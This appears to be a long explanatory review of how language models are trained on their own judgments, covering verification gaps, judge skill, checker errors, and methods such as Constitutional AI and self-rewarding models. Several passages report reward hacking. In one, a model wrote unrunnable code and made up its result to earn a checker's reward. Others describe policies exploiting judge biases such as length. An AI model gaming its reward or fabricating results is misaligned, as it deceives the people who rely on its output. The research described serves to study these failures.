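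In every model family, the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. The gap opened after some exposure and usually closed once both abilities were high, though it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers fell sharply, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then leveled off.

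After training on a changed fact, by contrast, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the new and the old as correct. A model in this state can't distinguish current answers from outdated ones when judging, and its own answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

The same pattern appears in much larger models. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Given a correct and a false score for the same game, the model will accept only the correct one in about 70% of cases, only the false one in about 2%, and both or neither in the rest.

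On this basis, *The Future of Facts* reinterprets the trivia result, arguing that the Qwen-2 models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough for the two abilities to converge. This fits the questions the models answered correctly, but it fits the rest less well, because even the 72B model got 58.5% of its answers wrong. It is more plausible that the models knew many facts well and did not know many others, with too few in between to produce a visible gap.

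The two studies also tested different abilities. In the invented-facts experiment, someone else supplied both the correct answer and the false one. In self-judgment, the model must produce the correct answer itself at least occasionally, and it must reject wrong answers that it found plausible enough to write. GPT-5.4's 50% on basketball scores could mean that it gets each game right half the time, in which case selecting among several attempts could help, or that it always gets the same half of the games right, in which case selection could not. The researchers did not test best-of-N selection. Their work shows that models can recognize facts more reliably than they recall them, which makes Song and colleagues' explanation too simple, but it does not overturn the finding that filtering failed to improve the trivia answers.

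### Knowing that something is wrong and saying what

A judge might sense that a text is flawed without being able to name the flaw. Saunders and colleagues studied this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) by fine-tuning models to critique summaries and showing the critiques to people rating the summaries. The critiques helped the raters find more flaws of every severity, with the largest increase in minor ones. The raters took only slightly longer and gave the summaries lower ratings. They edited just 15.3% of the model critiques they used.

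This works because confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI alignment researcher Jan Leike says that a person who struggles to find the bugs in a large program can check fairly easily whether a suspected bug is real. Similarly, a reader who is given a critique doesn't have to search for the flaw. Confirming that a text has no flaws is much harder, as a commenter on Wentworth's post objected, because no single critique can establish it.

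Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong. Their results suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't express in critiques. If so, a judge that has to justify its verdict may fail to use knowledge it would have used in a yes-or-no answer.

Later evidence suggests that this depends on the model and the task. In Song and colleagues' mathematics tests, the probability of "Correct" worked better than written justifications for two of the smallest models, which fits the earlier finding, but written judgments were more reliable for medium-sized and large models. Mathematics may suit written judgments because a model can write down the steps of checking a calculation, while it is harder to explain why a summary is dull.

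### A story, medical advice and a research plan

These results suggest that a gap is more likely under three conditions: finding an answer takes a lot of search, flaws are local and visible, and the judge needs no fact that the writer lacked. Sudoku meets all three, although the judge must also be able to carry out the check. Trivia fails the third, and its answers are too short for search to matter much. This is a rule of thumb drawn from a handful of experiments. Song and colleagues suggest that future research look for a measure that predicts which tasks a model can improve on.

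Judging a short story is fairly easy compared with writing one. Writing is hard because an early choice of narrator or setting constrains everything after it, and a model writing from left to right can't go back and change it. Many flaws are visible on the page, such as a character who knows something too soon or a metaphor that contradicts the one before it. The judge also needs few outside facts, except to assess originality, which depends on what other people have written. Self-judgment should therefore improve coherence and style more than originality. Improvement on flaws that spread across the whole story, such as a plot without tension, should fall somewhere in between.

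For medical advice, whether judging is easier depends more heavily on the kind of error. A judge can detect that an answer is confusing, lacks a question about how long the symptoms have lasted, or omits a warning to seek urgent care. If the model learned about a drug interaction in training but left it out, it may catch the omission when it judges the answer. Judging may also help with half-learned facts if some of the sampled answers contain the right one. But if the model has learned the wrong dose, it will write that dose and then rate it as correct, and sampling more answers will repeat the error. Motwani and colleagues' method raised scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, but clearer and more complete answers can raise the overall score even if the model's factual errors remain.

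Local flaws in a research plan are easier to judge than whether its central idea is right. A model that overlooked a missing control group, or a sample too small to detect the expected effect, may catch it on rereading. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026), an essay on open-ended discovery, describes two obstacles to judging an idea. The standard of success may be clear but the result slow or expensive to obtain, as with a drug candidate that needs years of clinical trials. In other cases, the available standards can't measure an idea's value at all. Entropy and the gene, for example, proved their worth through theories and experiments that did not exist when scientists introduced the concepts.

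A model that selects among its own research plans should end up with better-designed experiments, but there is little reason to expect it to pick the more promising hypotheses, because neither the writer nor the judge can learn the experiments' results by rereading the plan. It may even pick less promising ones, if the ideas that look soundest to the judge are the ones most like research it has already seen.

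## How does a gap turn into a better model?

The model changes only when it is trained on the selected outputs. Song and colleagues list three requirements for this training to improve the model: the outputs for a prompt must vary in quality, the judge's verdicts must carry information about that quality, and the updated model must reproduce the distribution of outputs that the judge selected.

The gap already reflects variation and informative judging, because it is zero without either of them. A failure to reproduce the selected distribution enters as an update error, a bound on how far the new model's average utility can lie from that of the selected outputs. This gives

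improvement ≥ gap − update error

If selection raises average quality by 0.03 (the gap) and the update error is 0.01, the model improves by at least 0.02. If the error exceeds the gap, the model may get better or worse. When quality is scored from 0 to 1, the error is at most the share of probability that the new model misplaces relative to the selected distribution. Misplacing 3% of the probability could cancel a gap of 0.03, but only if all of it moved from the best outputs to the worst. Song and colleagues note that the error is often small when the model is flexible enough to copy the selected distribution, so the gap usually matters more.

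### Quality diversity and judge skill

Motwani and colleagues split the gap into a part that depends on the policy's outputs and a part that depends on the judge. They use the simplest case, best-of-two, in which the policy writes two independent outputs, y and y′, for the same prompt. Δ is the quality of y minus the quality of y′, and p is the probability that the judge prefers y. They assume that the judge prefers y′ with probability 1 − p, so the order of presentation makes no difference and a coin toss settles ties.

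The chosen output has the quality of y′, plus Δ whenever the judge prefers y. The average gain over a single draw is therefore

gap = average of Δ × p

Both outputs come from the same distribution, so Δ averages zero, and subtracting ½ from p leaves the result unchanged:

gap = average of Δ × (p − ½)

Now let q be the probability that the judge prefers the better output of the pair. If y is better, Δ is positive and p equals q. If y′ is better, Δ and p − ½ both change sign, so their product stays the same. Either way,

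gap = average of |Δ| × (q − ½)

Multiplying and dividing by the average of |Δ| gives the factorization:

gap = quality diversity × judge skill

quality diversity = average of |Δ|

judge skill = average of |Δ| × (q − ½) / average of |Δ|

Quality diversity is the typical difference in true quality between two outputs for the same prompt. Eight stories with different plots but equal quality have a quality diversity of zero. Judge skill ranges from −½, for a judge that always picks the worse output, to +½, for a judge that always picks the better one. A judge that picks at random has a skill of 0.

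Skill differs from accuracy by giving more weight to pairs that are further apart in quality. Suppose half of the pairs differ in quality by 0.1 and half by 0.5. A judge that is right on 55% of the close pairs and 85% of the distant ones has an accuracy of 70% and a skill of 0.3. A judge with those percentages reversed is also 70% accurate, but its skill is 0.1, so its gap is a third as large.

Suppose a policy writes good stories (quality 0.8) 30% of the time and dull stories (quality 0.4) the other 70%. Two stories drawn from it will be one of each kind with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The stories in these mixed pairs differ in quality by 0.4, and other pairs have no difference, so quality diversity is 0.42 × 0.4 = 0.168. The table shows what happens with different judges, and after training has made good stories more common.

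| Good stories | Mixed pairs judged correctly | Diversity | Skill | Gap | Average quality, single draw | Average quality, best-of-two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0.168 | 0.2 | 0.0336 | 0.52 | 0.5536 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.168 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.168 | −0.1 | −0.0168 | 0.52 | 0.5032 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.072 | 0.2 | 0.0144 | 0.76 | 0.7744 |

### One small training step

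Motwani and colleagues then show that a positive gap also improves the model if the training step is small enough. Their idealized update is the solution given earlier for training with a KL penalty, except that β now multiplies the reward instead of dividing it. The update therefore weights each output by exp(β × reward), and a small β means a small step.

An output's reward is its win rate against random outputs from the current policy. A good story meets another good story 30% of the time and wins half of those comparisons. It meets a dull one the other 70% of the time, and the 70% judge prefers it in 70% of those. Its reward is 0.15 + 0.49 = 0.64. The same calculation gives a dull story 0.44.

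When β is small, this weight is close to 1 + β × reward. By the earlier formula that relates the gap to the covariance of weight and utility, the update changes average quality by about

β × covariance of quality and reward

For win rates, this covariance is exactly half the gap. The average win rate is ½, so the covariance equals the average of quality × win rate, minus half the average quality. Each of the two draws contributes equally to the quality of the judge's pick, so the average of quality × win rate is half the average quality of the pick. Subtracting leaves half the difference between the pick and a single draw:

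gain in average quality ≈ (β/2) × gap

In the example, the approximation gives a gain in average quality of 0.00168 for a step with β = 0.1, and the exact gain is 0.00169. With β = 1, the two figures are 0.0168 and 0.0174. If the reward combines several criteria, the gain depends on the weighted average of their gaps. Each gap is measured in overall quality, so a criterion that leads the judge to prefer worse stories overall reduces the gain even if the judge applies it perfectly.

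The covariance formula holds for scores as well as win rates, and it shows why correct rankings may not be enough. Suppose a judge always ranks the stories correctly but gives good ones 0.71 and dull ones 0.70. The covariance is 0.00084, a twentieth of the covariance from the 70% judge's win rates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for reward models. Training is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the outputs that the policy is likely to write, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises that minimum tenfold.

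Razin and colleagues also proved that the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one language model's outputs and similar scores to another's. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion weights, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the imperfect one's scores were further apart. A judge's usefulness therefore depends on the language model it judges, and can change as that model changes.

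### Three ways the signal ends

Because the gap is a product, it can vanish or turn negative in three ways. The simplest is that the outputs stop differing in quality. In the example, diversity rises from 0.168 to 0.2 as good stories go from 30% to 50% of the output, then falls to 0.072 at 90% and 0.008 at 99%. Progress slows even though the judge is as skilled as before. Diversity is also 0.072 when only 10% of the stories are good, so a small gap can mean either that the policy has nearly mastered the task or that it has converged on dull stories.

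Alternatively, the outputs still differ, but the judge can no longer identify which is better. The remaining differences may be too subtle for it to detect, or its right and wrong preferences may cancel out. For example, a judge that correctly penalizes broken plots but wrongly rewards padded endings can have strong, consistent preferences and zero skill.

The judge can also prefer worse outputs on average, in which case each small training step lowers true quality. This often happens because the model has learned to produce outputs that exploit the judge's errors. Song and colleagues note that a small set of ground-truth labels would let a developer detect when weights and utility are negatively related, and reverse the weights. For stories, the labels would have to be human preferences.

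These failures need different remedies, because keeping the outputs varied doesn't make a judge better at ranking them, and a better judge can't improve a policy whose outputs are all equally good.

### How often the judge can be wrong

The judge in the example misranks 30% of mixed pairs and still improves the model. If a perfect judge's verdicts flip at random with probability e, its skill falls to ½ − e. The gap therefore stays positive at any error rate below one half, and the errors weaken the signal without reversing it.

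*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for checkers that accept or reject one answer at a time. It defines J as the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Ranking pairs of answers by these verdicts, with ties broken at random, gives a skill of exactly J/2. The judge in an earlier example accepted 92% of correct answers and 62% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.30 and its skill is 0.15.

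In their simplified model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J decides whether the model improves, and p² × (1 − p)² plays a part like that of quality diversity, since it vanishes when the answers are all right or all wrong. If J is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect checker but ends in the same place. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

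Other experiments also show considerable tolerance for random errors, though it varies between models. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), describes a Qwen model that reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed at 30%. Slower learning also produces a worse model when training stops early. In a study with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

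Checker errors that depend on some feature of the output are more dangerous than random ones, because training can make that feature more common. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

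The two words had different effects because the model learned a way of answering along with each word. Answers that began with "Certainly" still contained sound arithmetic, but once nearly every answer included the word, nearly every answer received full reward, which left the model little to learn from. In the factorization, skill had fallen to about zero. To include "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the result, so the checker was now giving higher rewards to worse answers.

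Egashira and colleagues found that a checker's initial error rate did not predict how well training went. One checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. Making it accept errors in only one of those directions reduced its initial error rate but made training worse. Another checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all the correct answers were in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and went on to improve at arithmetic.

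The English example suggests that wrongly rejecting good work does less harm than wrongly accepting bad work, if the policy has another way to do the work well. A story judge that unfairly marks down first-person narrators will push the policy towards third-person stories, which may be just as good. One that overrates ornate vocabulary will push the policy towards ornate vocabulary whether or not the stories improve. A judge that is often wrong is therefore useful only if training can't increase the reward by making the judge's mistakes more common. Random errors meet that condition, but model judges tend to have consistent biases, so a story judge that is wrong 30% of the time is riskier than the experiments with random flips suggest.

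An improved test score is also weaker evidence of a useful judge than the theory implies. In theory, a judge that assigns rewards at random has no skill and should produce no systematic improvement. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may have amplified a useful habit the model already had, or the model may have seen the test questions before. A comparison run with random rewards can show how much of an improvement comes from the judge.

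### Beyond the first step

Motwani and colleagues present their result as explaining the mechanism, not as a guarantee for practical training. The result assumes that the update changes every output's probability exactly as the formula requires. Real training estimates each win rate from a few stories and changes weights that all prompts share, so improving the model's output on one prompt can make its output on another worse.

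The result also holds only for small steps. Suppose that flashy, incoherent stories with a quality of 0 replace some of the dull ones in the example and make up 1% of all stories. The judge always prefers them, but only about 2% of pairs match one with another kind of story, so the gap is still positive, at 0.028. One update with β = 4 raises average quality from 0.516 to 0.557. An update with β = 10 instead lowers it to 0.362, because flashy stories then make up almost half of the output. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, optimizing harder for a fixed imperfect reward either moves the true reward in only one direction or makes it change direction exactly once.

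Many small steps can lead to the same outcome, because a frozen judge may have a positive gap on the original policy's outputs but a negative one on the trained policy's. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a traffic example. The stand-in reward tracked the real goal well for ordinary human driving, but stopped tracking it when the trained policy left cars standing indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

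Each step therefore needs a positive gap for the policy at that step. A developer can't tell from the training reward when the gap has closed, because win rates within a group always average ½, whether the stories are improving or getting worse. To find out, the developer needs fresh outputs from the current policy and some judgment of them from outside the loop.

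## How have language models been trained on their own judgments?

Researchers began training models on model judgments about two years before Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap. The best-known early methods date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are outdated. Developers still use versions of these methods to train much larger models.

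### Constitutional AI

Training an assistant to avoid harm used to require people to compare pairs of answers and mark the less harmful one. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had a model make these judgments instead, using 16 written principles. They started with a model that had learned from human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm.

Training began with critique and revision. The model first answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. In one example, the prompt asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The model then received a fixed instruction to point out what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that the hack would invade the neighbor's privacy. After another instruction to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hack. The model revised each answer four times this way, each time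 using a principle drawn at random. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

The largest model, with 52 billion weights, revised its answers almost as well without writing critiques first. Its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. This fits Saunders and colleagues' suggestion that models have knowledge about flaws that doesn't appear in their critiques.

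The fine-tuned model next wrote two answers to each provoking prompt, and another model judged them. This judge was usually a related model that had received only its initial training. It read the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the answers labeled (A) and (B). The probabilities it gave to the two letters, rescaled to sum to 100%, became the training labels. These labels worked much better than recording only the winner. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% improved the results. A reward model learned from the labels, and reinforcement learning then trained the fine-tuned model to score well on it.

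The method replaced human labels for harm with 182,831 comparisons from the judge, but the reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, 43% of all the comparisons. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, all 16 principles, and worked examples for the judge.

Crowd workers rated the resulting model as less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. But the comparison favored the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these workers to prefer refusals that gave reasons over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a clearer statement of what the developers wanted, which a written principle can provide with little effort. With too much training, the model began adding stock reassurance, telling users that they were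 "valid, valued, and cared for".

Researchers later used AI feedback to train models for answer quality in general. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the model being trained can then learn to give answers that the judging model rates highly instead of answers that people prefer.

### Reinforcement Learning Contemplation

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, first tested the claim that evaluating text is easier for a model than writing it, then built their method on that claim. The method used neither written principles nor human comparisons.

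The test used FLAN-T5, a family of small models from Google. Each model received a few words, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, and had to write a sentence about an everyday scene using all of them. People checked the sentences, and the same model then judged whether each one met the requirement. Models of every size judged sentences correctly more often than they wrote correct ones, with a gap of 15 percentage points among the smaller models.

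Those two percentages are not really comparable. A model that writes an acceptable sentence 40% of the time could judge its own sentences with 60% accuracy by rejecting all of them, which would be useless for selecting the good ones. Pang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and add that the accuracy of the verdicts depends on the quality of the text.

Their other tests come closer to measuring a gap. On 12 reasoning tasks, they let the model reject its own answer once and write another. Accuracy rose on 11 of the tasks and stayed the same on the other, with an average gain of about 2 points. They also had the model pick the best of three summaries it had written. On all three automatic measures they used, the chosen summaries were closer to the reference summaries than the three were on average. The model's judgments were therefore of some use, even though its preferences correlated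 only weakly with those measures (0.16 to 0.26 for summaries).

During training, a frozen copy of the model judged whether each reasoning answer was correct and scored translations and summaries from 1 to 10. PPO then trained the policy with these judgments as rewards, plus a KL penalty. The main model had 780 million weights. Its average accuracy on the reasoning tasks rose by 5.6 points. Its BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text, rose from 0.818 to 0.86 for translations and from 0.886 to 0.899 for summaries.

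Some of these gains are less impressive than the average gain. On Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no puzzles, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.9%, which is about what guessing would give. Training on the correct answers raised it to 72.2%. Google had also already fine-tuned FLAN-T5 on a large collection of labeled tasks, so the judge had learned much from human labels. Pang and colleagues illustrate their claim with the example of an attractive story, which is easier to assess than to write, but they did not test stories. They also left open whether a frozen judge would still be good enough once the policy had improved.

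### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University used one model as both policy and judge, so the judge changed along with the policy. They started with Llama 2 70B, a base model, and the model from each round of training wrote and judged the answers for the next.

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. One set contained 3,200 requests with good human answers. The other was for teaching the model to judge answers. People had ranked several answers to the same request, and a model wrote a justification and a score for each answer. They kept 1,630 of these evaluations, all from cases where the scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

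Each self-judged round then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new requests in the style of the seed data.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each request.
3. The same model scored every answer three times out of five, and the program averaged the scores. The instructions added a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. DPO trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. The program dropped the request if they tied.

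For example, if the four averages were 3.0, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.3, the model would be trained to prefer the 4.3 answer to the 3.0 answer, and the other two would not be used. Including the lowest-scoring answer mattered, because adding only the high-scoring answers to the training data did not help.

The paper describes three iterations, but the model was trained on its own judgments only in the last two, because the first used only the seed data. The table shows the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo after each iteration, on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column shows how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

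| Iteration | New training data | Win rate | Average answer length | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seed data | 9.9% | 1,092 characters | 78.7% |
| 2 | 3,964 self-judged pairs | 15.4% | 1,552 characters | 80.4% |
| 3 | 6,942 self-judged pairs | 20.4% | 2,552 characters | 81.7% |

GPT-4 also compared the models directly with each other. The second model beat the first in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 11.7%, and the rest were ties. The third beat the second in 47.7% and lost in 12.5%.

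The win rate may have doubled partly because the answers became 2.3 times as long, since language models that act as judges tend to favor longer answers. GPT-4 may have shared this bias with the model that judged its own answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that later models had a larger advantage over a model fine-tuned only on the human answers. The gain is therefore unlikely to come entirely from GPT-4's preferences. But the sample was small, the raters were the researchers, and people can also favor longer answers.

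The model showed no such improvement on tests with an answer key. Between the first iteration and the third, its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on trivia. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. In its method, the model judges individual steps of a solution instead.

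The model also became a better judge, but most of that improvement came from people. Before any training on judging, the fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The seed evaluations raised this by 13.6 points, and the two self-judged rounds added only 3 more. A follow-up called Meta-Rewarding, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), trains the judging skill directly. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-weight Llama model improved when its training verdicts initially agreed with GPT-5's about 85% of the time, and got worse when they agreed only 72% of the time.

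### Majority voting

For questions with short answers, a model's answers can be used to set the reward without the model judging any of them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model solve each mathematics problem 32 times. A program extracted the final answers, treated the most common one as correct, and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it.

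This works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers. Out of 32 attempts, about 13 will give the right answer and about 3 will give each wrong one. The vote will almost always be correct, even though the model is usually wrong. But if half of the attempts make the same mistake, the vote will usually pick it and training will reinforce it.

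At its best, the method roughly doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems outside its training data. With two of the three training sets, it matched reinforcement learning that used the correct answers, but accuracy could collapse if training went on too long. The gain over the untrained model probably overstates the value of the vote, because the same model's mathematics scores also rose with random rewards in the research that Gupta and Joshi surveyed.

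The procedure doesn't work for stories. No two of 32 stories would be identical, so each would form a group of one and receive the same reward. A program could instead group similar stories, but then it would reward the most typical plot. If 20 of the 32 stories ended with the discovery that the narrator is dead, the vote would favor that ending, and the next batch would contain more stories that end that way. Good stories don't have to resemble each other the way correct answers to a sum do. Pang and colleagues had already noted that voting among samples suits reasoning problems.

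A related reward, which does not require a final answer, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own output. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for training with this reward. A program can compute it for any text, but it measures how typical the text is for the model. The paper's single-round result defines training as a failure if the model gives its most probable output a probability of one half or less. That definition is sensible for a calculation, but a model trained to write fiction would have to produce the same story more than half the time to succeed. Despite the paper's title, its guarantees therefore do not explain why written verdicts improved the open-ended answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

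Voting can still help with open-ended work if it is applied to the model's verdicts instead of its outputs, because a verdict is a short answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its V3 model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), voting over six verdicts raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judging pairs of answers, from 87.0% to 89.6%. DeepSeek then used the model's verdicts, with voting, as feedback on open-ended questions during training. Any bias that the verdicts share remains after voting.

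### What laboratories disclose

DeepSeek has since made self-judgment a larger part of its training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek stopped training a separate reward model on large numbers of human labels. Instead, the policy judges outputs using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and writing together. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also judged its own open-ended answers.

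*DeepSeek-V4* is the clearest public evidence that self-judged training works outside small research models, but the evidence is thin. The paper reports that the method produces robust scoring and better performance with a "minimal" set of human annotations. Its description of the method doesn't include the number of annotations, the judge's accuracy, or a comparison with a separate judge, so readers can't tell how much of the models' quality comes from training this way.

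Other Chinese laboratories describe mixed systems. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI, combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model, one of which is a language model that writes out its evaluations. It also uses answers written by human experts as training examples of style and quality, so that the model does not learn only from model-written text.

In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun describes a judge that compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer. The judge was trained on curated preference pairs, so this is not pure self-judgment. The reward can rise as the answers improve, unlike a win rate against other answers in the same group, but it stops distinguishing good answers from better ones once the model being trained beats the reference nearly every time. StepFun also penalizes length and gives no reward to answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent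 language. The judge probably did not catch these faults reliably by itself, since StepFun would otherwise have had little reason to add these rules.

The leading American companies say less. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Supervising could mean scoring answers or watching the training run for problems. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI lists changes to its "grading during reinforcement learning" among the alignment improvements but does not identify the grader. OpenAI's summary of the training data, prepared under the EU's AI Act, mentions synthetic data and human-generated text only in general terms.

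More recently, Anthropic has trained Claude on model-written documents about its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Anthropic reports that this improved Claude's alignment and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Here models wrote training text rather than scoring answers. It is unclear from these statements by OpenAI and Anthropic what share of the reward for open-ended work comes from a model's own judgments, from other models or from people.

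### What still comes from outside

Every method here needed some input that the model did not produce itself. The table sorts these inputs for the four methods whose developers described them in most detail.

| Method | Standard for judging | Prompts | Human answers or labels | Help from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 16 principles | 42,496 from people, the rest from a model | 135,296 helpfulness comparisons | A separate pre-trained judge |
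| Pang and colleagues | A short question about correctness or quality | Existing datasets | None during training | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | A five-point scale | Model-written, based on human examples | 3,200 answers, and rankings used to select 1,630 evaluations | One model wrote prompts, another helped choose when to stop |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Agreement on the final answer | Existing mathematics problems | None in the reward | None |

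Models trained on their own judgments can still depend on an outside check to decide when to stop training, which is easy to overlook. Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of their model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compare its answers with those of the previous copy. These comparisons influenced which version they kept, though they weren't used as rewards. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to stop training before accuracy collapses. Such checks may matter as much as the labels that self-training removes.

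In methods that rely on a rubric, the human input comes through the rubric. The people who ran the story-writing experiment with Qwen3-4B wrote its criteria, and in Rubrics as Rewards (2025), a judge likewise scores answers against written criteria. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) starts with an expert's critiques and scores of 1,000-word stories. A model condenses them into a rubric that a cheaper, weaker judge can apply during training. The expert then needs to evaluate only a sample of the stories, but the rubric captures only the parts of the expert's judgment that can be put into written instructions.

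Models can also write the rubrics. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), a model writes one to five weighted criteria from a piece of source material, a problem and a reference answer. The source material and reference answer supply information that the judge might otherwise lack. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy being trained acts as a research agent and writes the rubrics for its own rewards. This saves more human work, but the rubric will leave out any quality whose importance isn't reflected in either the policy's existing knowledge or its research.

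The starting model is also an outside input. Bai and colleagues began with a model already trained on human feedback to be helpful, and FLAN-T5 had already been trained on labeled tasks. So training "without labels" usually means that nobody judged individual outputs during that run, or only that nobody judged them for one quality, such as harm.

A small amount of human input can also have a large influence. Writing sixteen principles takes far less work than judging 182,831 comparisons, but the program drew one principle at random for each comparison, so a single badly worded principle would have shaped about 11,400 verdicts.

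## Does it matter how the judge is asked?

The same judge can give a useful reward or a nearly useless one, depending on what the developer asks it. The developer can ask for an overall score, a score based on a rubric, or a comparison of two outputs, either overall or on one criterion.

### Adding a rubric to a score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a rubric improves on an overall score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger model wrote a separate rubric for each question and labeled every criterion Essential (weight 1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) or Pitfall (0.9, earned by avoiding a common mistake). The reward was the weight of the criteria an answer met, divided by the total weight.

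One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric has two essential criteria (the right formula and a safe first dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. A brief answer that meets both essential criteria and avoids the pitfall scores 2.9/5.3, or 0.55. An answer that gets the dose wrong but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, describe this as a general weakness of fixed weights, which let success on many lesser criteria outweigh a decisive failure. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up the weights.

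Rubrics helped considerably. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with a rubric for each prompt scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on plain overall scores. Part of the difference arose because the model that wrote the rubrics had seen a reference answer. Rubrics written without the reference answer gave 32.0%, about the same as the 31.7% from showing the judge the reference answer and asking for an overall score. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

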